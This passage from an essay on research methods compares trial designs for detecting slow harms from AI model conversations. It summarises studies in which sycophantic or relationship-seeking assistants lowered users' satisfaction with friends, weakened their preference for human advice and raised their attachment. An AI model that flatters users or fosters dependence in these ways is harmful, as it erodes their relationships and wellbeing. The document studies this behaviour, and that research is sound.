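Suppose each sycophantic conversation lowers a user's satisfaction with their friends by 0.01 standard deviations, and these losses add up without fading. The effect of one conversation would be too small to notice, but after 60 conversations, a user whose assistant was always sycophantic would be 0.6 standard deviations less satisfied than one whose assistant never was.

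A parallel-group trial with two equal groups needs 4 × 7.85 / d² people in total, where 7.85 is the constant used earlier for 80% power at the 5% level. If d is 0.6, this comes to 87.2, so 88 people are enough, 44 in each group.

In an MRT with a randomization probability of 0.5, the number of sycophantic conversations each user has (the dose) varies only by chance. The average is 30 and the standard deviation is √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.87, so about 95% of users have between 23 and 37. A user with 37 would be only 0.14 standard deviations less satisfied than one with 23. To detect the loss, an analyst would have to relate users' final satisfaction to these differences in dose. The number of users needed is 7.85 divided by the variance of the dose (15) and by the square of the loss per conversation (0.0001), or about 5,200.

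The same method reproduces the first result. In the parallel-group trial, everyone has either 0 or 60 sycophantic conversations, so the variance of the dose is 30², or 900. Dividing 7.85 by 900 × 0.0001 gives 87.2. The variance is 60 times as large as in the MRT, so the parallel-group trial needs a sixtieth as many people.

Both calculations assume that researchers measure satisfaction once, at the end. Measuring it only the morning after each conversation and estimating the immediate effect would not reduce the number of people needed, because the usual formula also gives about 5,200 for a proximal effect of 0.01. Relating every morning's rating to all the sycophantic conversations so far would reduce it a great deal. If stable differences between people make up half of the variance and the rest is independent from day to day, the MRT would need about 250 people and the parallel-group trial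 about ten. But satisfaction with friends can drift for weeks because of a new job or a move, which makes slow effects harder to detect. The MRT would therefore probably need between 250 and 5,200 people.

An MRT is even worse at detecting harm that starts only after a certain dose. If harm began at the 40th sycophantic conversation, only about one user in 150 would ever reach that point.

### Three weeks of sycophancy

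In their longitudinal study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes: how well participants felt other people understood them (d = −0.08), intellectual humility (d = 0.01) and rating themselves above average (d = 0.06). The fourth outcome was participants' preference for asking close friends and family for advice over asking the AI. On a seven-point scale, this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

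Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20, adjusted p = .022). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Participants with the neutral assistant rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them, compared with 0.13 points for participants with the sycophantic assistant. The researchers suggest that friends seemed less satisfying because the AI came so close to matching them. This is plausible, but they had listed satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs replication. The neutral assistant may also have contributed to the difference by raising satisfaction.

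An MRT with only proximal outcomes would have shown that people felt better and more understood after sycophantic conversations, and found them more helpful. A team with no other data would probably have recommended sycophancy. Adding a satisfaction question at the end would have helped little. If a difference of 0.20 built up evenly over 12 conversations, each would contribute about 0.017. Detecting the full difference would take about 785 people in a two-group trial and about 9,400 in an MRT.

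Nobody knows whether the loss builds up in this way. The change in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and persisted, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would grow over months or level off.

### Four weeks with a warmer assistant

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom an AI assistant with one of five levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. Participants talked to their assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones.

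Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so attachment may not have grown steadily. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

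Four weeks of a warmer assistant had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals make an average harm or benefit much larger than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely at this dose. They don't rule out serious effects on a few people, or effects that take longer than a month to appear.

If the researchers had instead re-randomized the strength each day, they would have found that warmth made conversations more engaging and slightly improved people's mood. They might also have seen the appeal fade, but probably more slowly, since each user would have used the warm versions on only some days. They could not have learned which version made people sad to stop, because after five days a user might have talked to all five.

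A single conversation may have little lasting effect. In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to one of the versions once and answered the final questions a month later. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on their desire for AI companionship (+1.3 points), whereas it raised that desire by 5.8 points after a month of daily conversations. The researchers did not randomize people between the two trials, so other differences may explain part of the contrast.

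### When people choose their own dose

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of chatbot type and conversation type for four weeks. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The assigned combination had no significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever combination they were assigned, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

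The control conditions limit what the null results can show. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial did not test whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Some of the analyses used the open-ended group as the reference, but its participants could talk about personal matters too, so the non-personal group would have been a clearer contrast to the personal group. Participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average.

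An MRT could have randomized voice or topic every day and measured mood afterwards. This would probably have estimated a voice's effect on mood that evening more precisely, but it would have been no better at measuring the effects of heavy use, because participants would still have chosen how long to talk.

### Two weeks without AI

To measure the effects of AI use, researchers have to randomize use itself. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

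Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = .028). Two weeks after the 14 days ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also reported talking to more people each day, and this difference grew over time. Some participants wrote that they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general wellbeing or working time.

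This is the most direct evidence that ordinary AI use may make people lonelier, but it's not strong. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have made an effort to see people. They could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. In the 14-day group, 14% missed the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, though a reweighted analysis gave similar results. The trial also tested AI use as a whole, so sycophancy may have had little to do with the result.

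An MRT could block AI on randomly chosen days, but people would respond differently to a blocked day than to a two-week block. Someone who needs a recipe can wait a day, but may ring their mother if the block lasts two weeks. Daily blocking would therefore probably miss much of the effect on social contact. It would also miss effects that appear late. The 14-day group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group at the follow-up, but not at the end of the two weeks.

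Other experiments suggest that a chat can be pleasant without bringing lasting relief from loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, whose results suggest that talking to a chatbot can make people feel better about the conversation and still leave them lonelier.

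### Randomizing in blocks of weeks

Researchers can make users' doses differ more by randomizing less often. In the example with 60 conversations, the number of people needed is about 87 times the number of random draws per person. If the 60 conversations take place over eight weeks, the trial needs about 700 people with a new draw every week, 350 with a draw every two weeks, and 175 with a draw every four weeks.

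Longer blocks also give an effect time to develop. But if the losses never fade, a gap between blocks won't remove them, and a user who has had four weeks of flattery starts the next block less satisfied than before. Researchers therefore have to relate the final outcome to the number of sycophantic blocks each user received, or compare users in the first block only, which amounts to a short parallel-group trial.

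### SMARTs and hybrids

In a SMART, the second random draw usually depends on how a person responded to the first treatment. *Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs* (Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey, 2026) describes M-Bridge, a study that aimed to reduce heavy drinking among 591 first-year students. The researchers first randomized when each student received an online programme, either before the autumn term or during its first month. Students then reported their drinking every two weeks. The researchers randomized the 158 identified as heavy drinkers again, to either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to talk to an online coach.

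M-Bridge was also a hybrid, because it contained an MRT. Before each two-weekly report, the researchers randomly chose whether to send a prompt about the benefits of reporting for the student or about the benefits for others. Researchers can ask four kinds of question of such a design:

- Which sequence of slow treatments works best, averaged over the prompts?
- Which prompt works best, averaged over the slow treatments?
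- Which sequence works best if everyone gets the same prompt?
- Which prompt works best for people who follow a given sequence?

A standard MRT analysis can give the wrong answer here, because only some people are randomized in the second slow draw. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with a true effect of 0.7, the standard analysis was off by 0.06 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time. Their method, which weights people by the chance of following each sequence, was unbiased.

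The method gave only suggestive results when applied to M-Bridge. Among students who started the programme late, the average maximum number of drinks in a day was 4.5 if heavy drinkers were offered the coach (95% interval 3.3 to 5.8) and 3.4 if they got the email (2.3 to 4.6). The method covers proximal outcomes but not yet distal ones.

A hybrid trial of an assistant could randomize each user to a more or a less affirming version for two months. It would then re-randomize users whose satisfaction with friends had fallen, either switching them to a neutral version or keeping their version and adding a weekly suggestion to see a friend. Throughout, the trial could also randomize whether the assistant suggests, in each conversation, talking to the person concerned. The first randomization alone would show whether affirmation does slow harm. The second is worth adding only if the team also wants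 to know how to repair that harm.

### The distal causal excursion effect

Researchers who already have MRT data can still ask how single treatments affected an outcome at the end. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines the quantity for this as

τ(t, s) = E[ Y(D with Aₜ = 1) − Y(D with Aₜ = 0) | Sₜ = s ]

- **Y** is the distal outcome, such as satisfaction with friends after eight weeks.
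- **D** is the trial's own rule for randomizing treatment at every decision point.
- **D with Aₜ = 1** is the same rule, except that the user gets the treatment at decision point t if available. **D with Aₜ = 0** withholds it at that point.
- **E** and **Sₜ = s** mean what they did before, an average over users who have certain features at that moment.

Like the ordinary causal excursion effect, this effect changes one treatment and leaves the earlier ones random. But it also leaves all later treatments random and follows their consequences to the end of the trial. If flattery tonight brings a user back for ten more conversations, tonight's effect includes any change those conversations make to the user's satisfaction. The average also includes moments when the user is unavailable and the treatment can't do anything, which the ordinary effect leaves out.

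Qian applied the method to the 37 people in HeartSteps, with average daily steps in week six as the distal outcome. One suggestion in the first five weeks raised that average by an estimated 69 steps (95% interval −107 to 245). Five weeks contain 175 decision points, so if such effects added up, a participant who got every suggestion would walk about 12,000 more steps a day than one who got none. That total is implausibly large, which shows how imprecise the estimate is. The estimate was 344 steps (−74 to 761) for the first suggestion and declined for later ones. Qian concludes that early suggestions may matter most for forming a habit, but the data are also compatible with no effect at any point.

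The method doesn't solve the problem of low statistical power. In the example with a loss of 0.01 per conversation, the distal causal excursion effect is exactly −0.01, and detecting it from final satisfaction still takes about 5,200 people.

It also doesn't compare always flattering with never flattering. Suppose sycophancy does harm only when two sycophantic conversations occur in a row, and each such pair lowers final satisfaction by 0.01. Sixty sycophantic conversations in a row contain 59 pairs and lower satisfaction by 0.59. In a trial with a randomization probability of 0.25, a typical sycophantic conversation has a one-in-four chance of forming a pair with the conversation before it and the same chance with the one after. Its average effect is therefore −0.005, and the effects of all 60 conversations add up to about −0.3, half the true difference. Trials with different probabilities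 would give different answers, as they do for proximal effects.

Qian leaves two further questions to future work: how the effect differs from person to person, and whether the proximal outcome causes the distal one. A team that finds better moods and lower satisfaction won't know whether the first led to the second.

### A combined design

The design suggested earlier can measure both slow and immediate effects. It randomizes each user to a high or low rate of affirmation, then randomizes each of their conversations at that rate. Suppose a trial lasts 24 weeks and users average 60 conversations about personal matters. The table uses the same loss of 0.01 per affirming conversation and assumes that everyone responds alike.

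| Probability of affirmation in the two groups | Affirming conversations per user, on average | Difference in final satisfaction | Users needed to detect that difference | Users needed to detect a proximal effect of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (ordinary MRT) | 30 and 30 | None | About 5,200, using chance differences in dose | 53 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 15 and 45 | 0.30 | 350 | 70 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 6 and 54 | 0.48 | 138 | 146 |
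| 0 and 1 (parallel-group trial) | 0 and 60 | 0.60 | 88 | Impossible |

Rates of 0.1 and 0.9 suit a small sample best, because about 146 people would be enough to answer both questions. But users in those groups would seldom get the rarer reply, which would make it hard to learn when affirmation helps or harms. Rates of 0.25 and 0.75 are a better choice for a team that can recruit 350 people.

With 350 users, the team could also test whether an affirming conversation has a smaller effect on people who get many of them than on people who get fewer. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two effects takes 280 users, or 406 if individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.2.

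Suppose an affirming conversation raises mood the next morning by 0.15 standard deviations in the low-rate group and by 0.05 in the high-rate group, and final satisfaction is 0.3 lower in the high-rate group. Both mood effects are positive, so on their own they would be a reason for more affirmation, but the difference in final satisfaction between the groups would be a reason against it.

The fictional eight-week trial could not be adapted in this way without major changes. With ten randomized conversations per user, the two groups would differ by only five affirming conversations. The expected effect would then be 0.05 standard deviations, and the trial would need more than 12,000 people to detect it. The limit of six affirming conversations per user would reduce the difference further. A longer trial with a higher limit is easier to justify if the product already affirms users in about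 three quarters of these conversations.

The main analysis should compare users by their assigned group, not by how many affirming conversations they had. Researchers should also measure satisfaction before the trial. If it correlates at 0.7 with final satisfaction, adjusting for it reduces the number of users needed from 350 to about 180.

Even this design can't show what happens at rates it didn't include. Final satisfaction at rates of 0.25 and 0.75 could fit either a steady loss or a sudden one beyond 30 affirming conversations. A third group at 0.5 would help distinguish the two, but adding one would require many more people.

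Keeping people in a long trial may be harder than recruiting them. If a fifth of users miss the final survey, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the team needs to start with 438 people instead of 350. Losses can be much worse over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a non-randomized study in which only 439 of 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI answered a second survey about a year later, and 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A trial that surveyed only people who still used the assistant would miss everyone who had quit, including any who left because it had harmed them. The team should therefore contact participants outside the assistant for the final survey and pay them enough to answer it.
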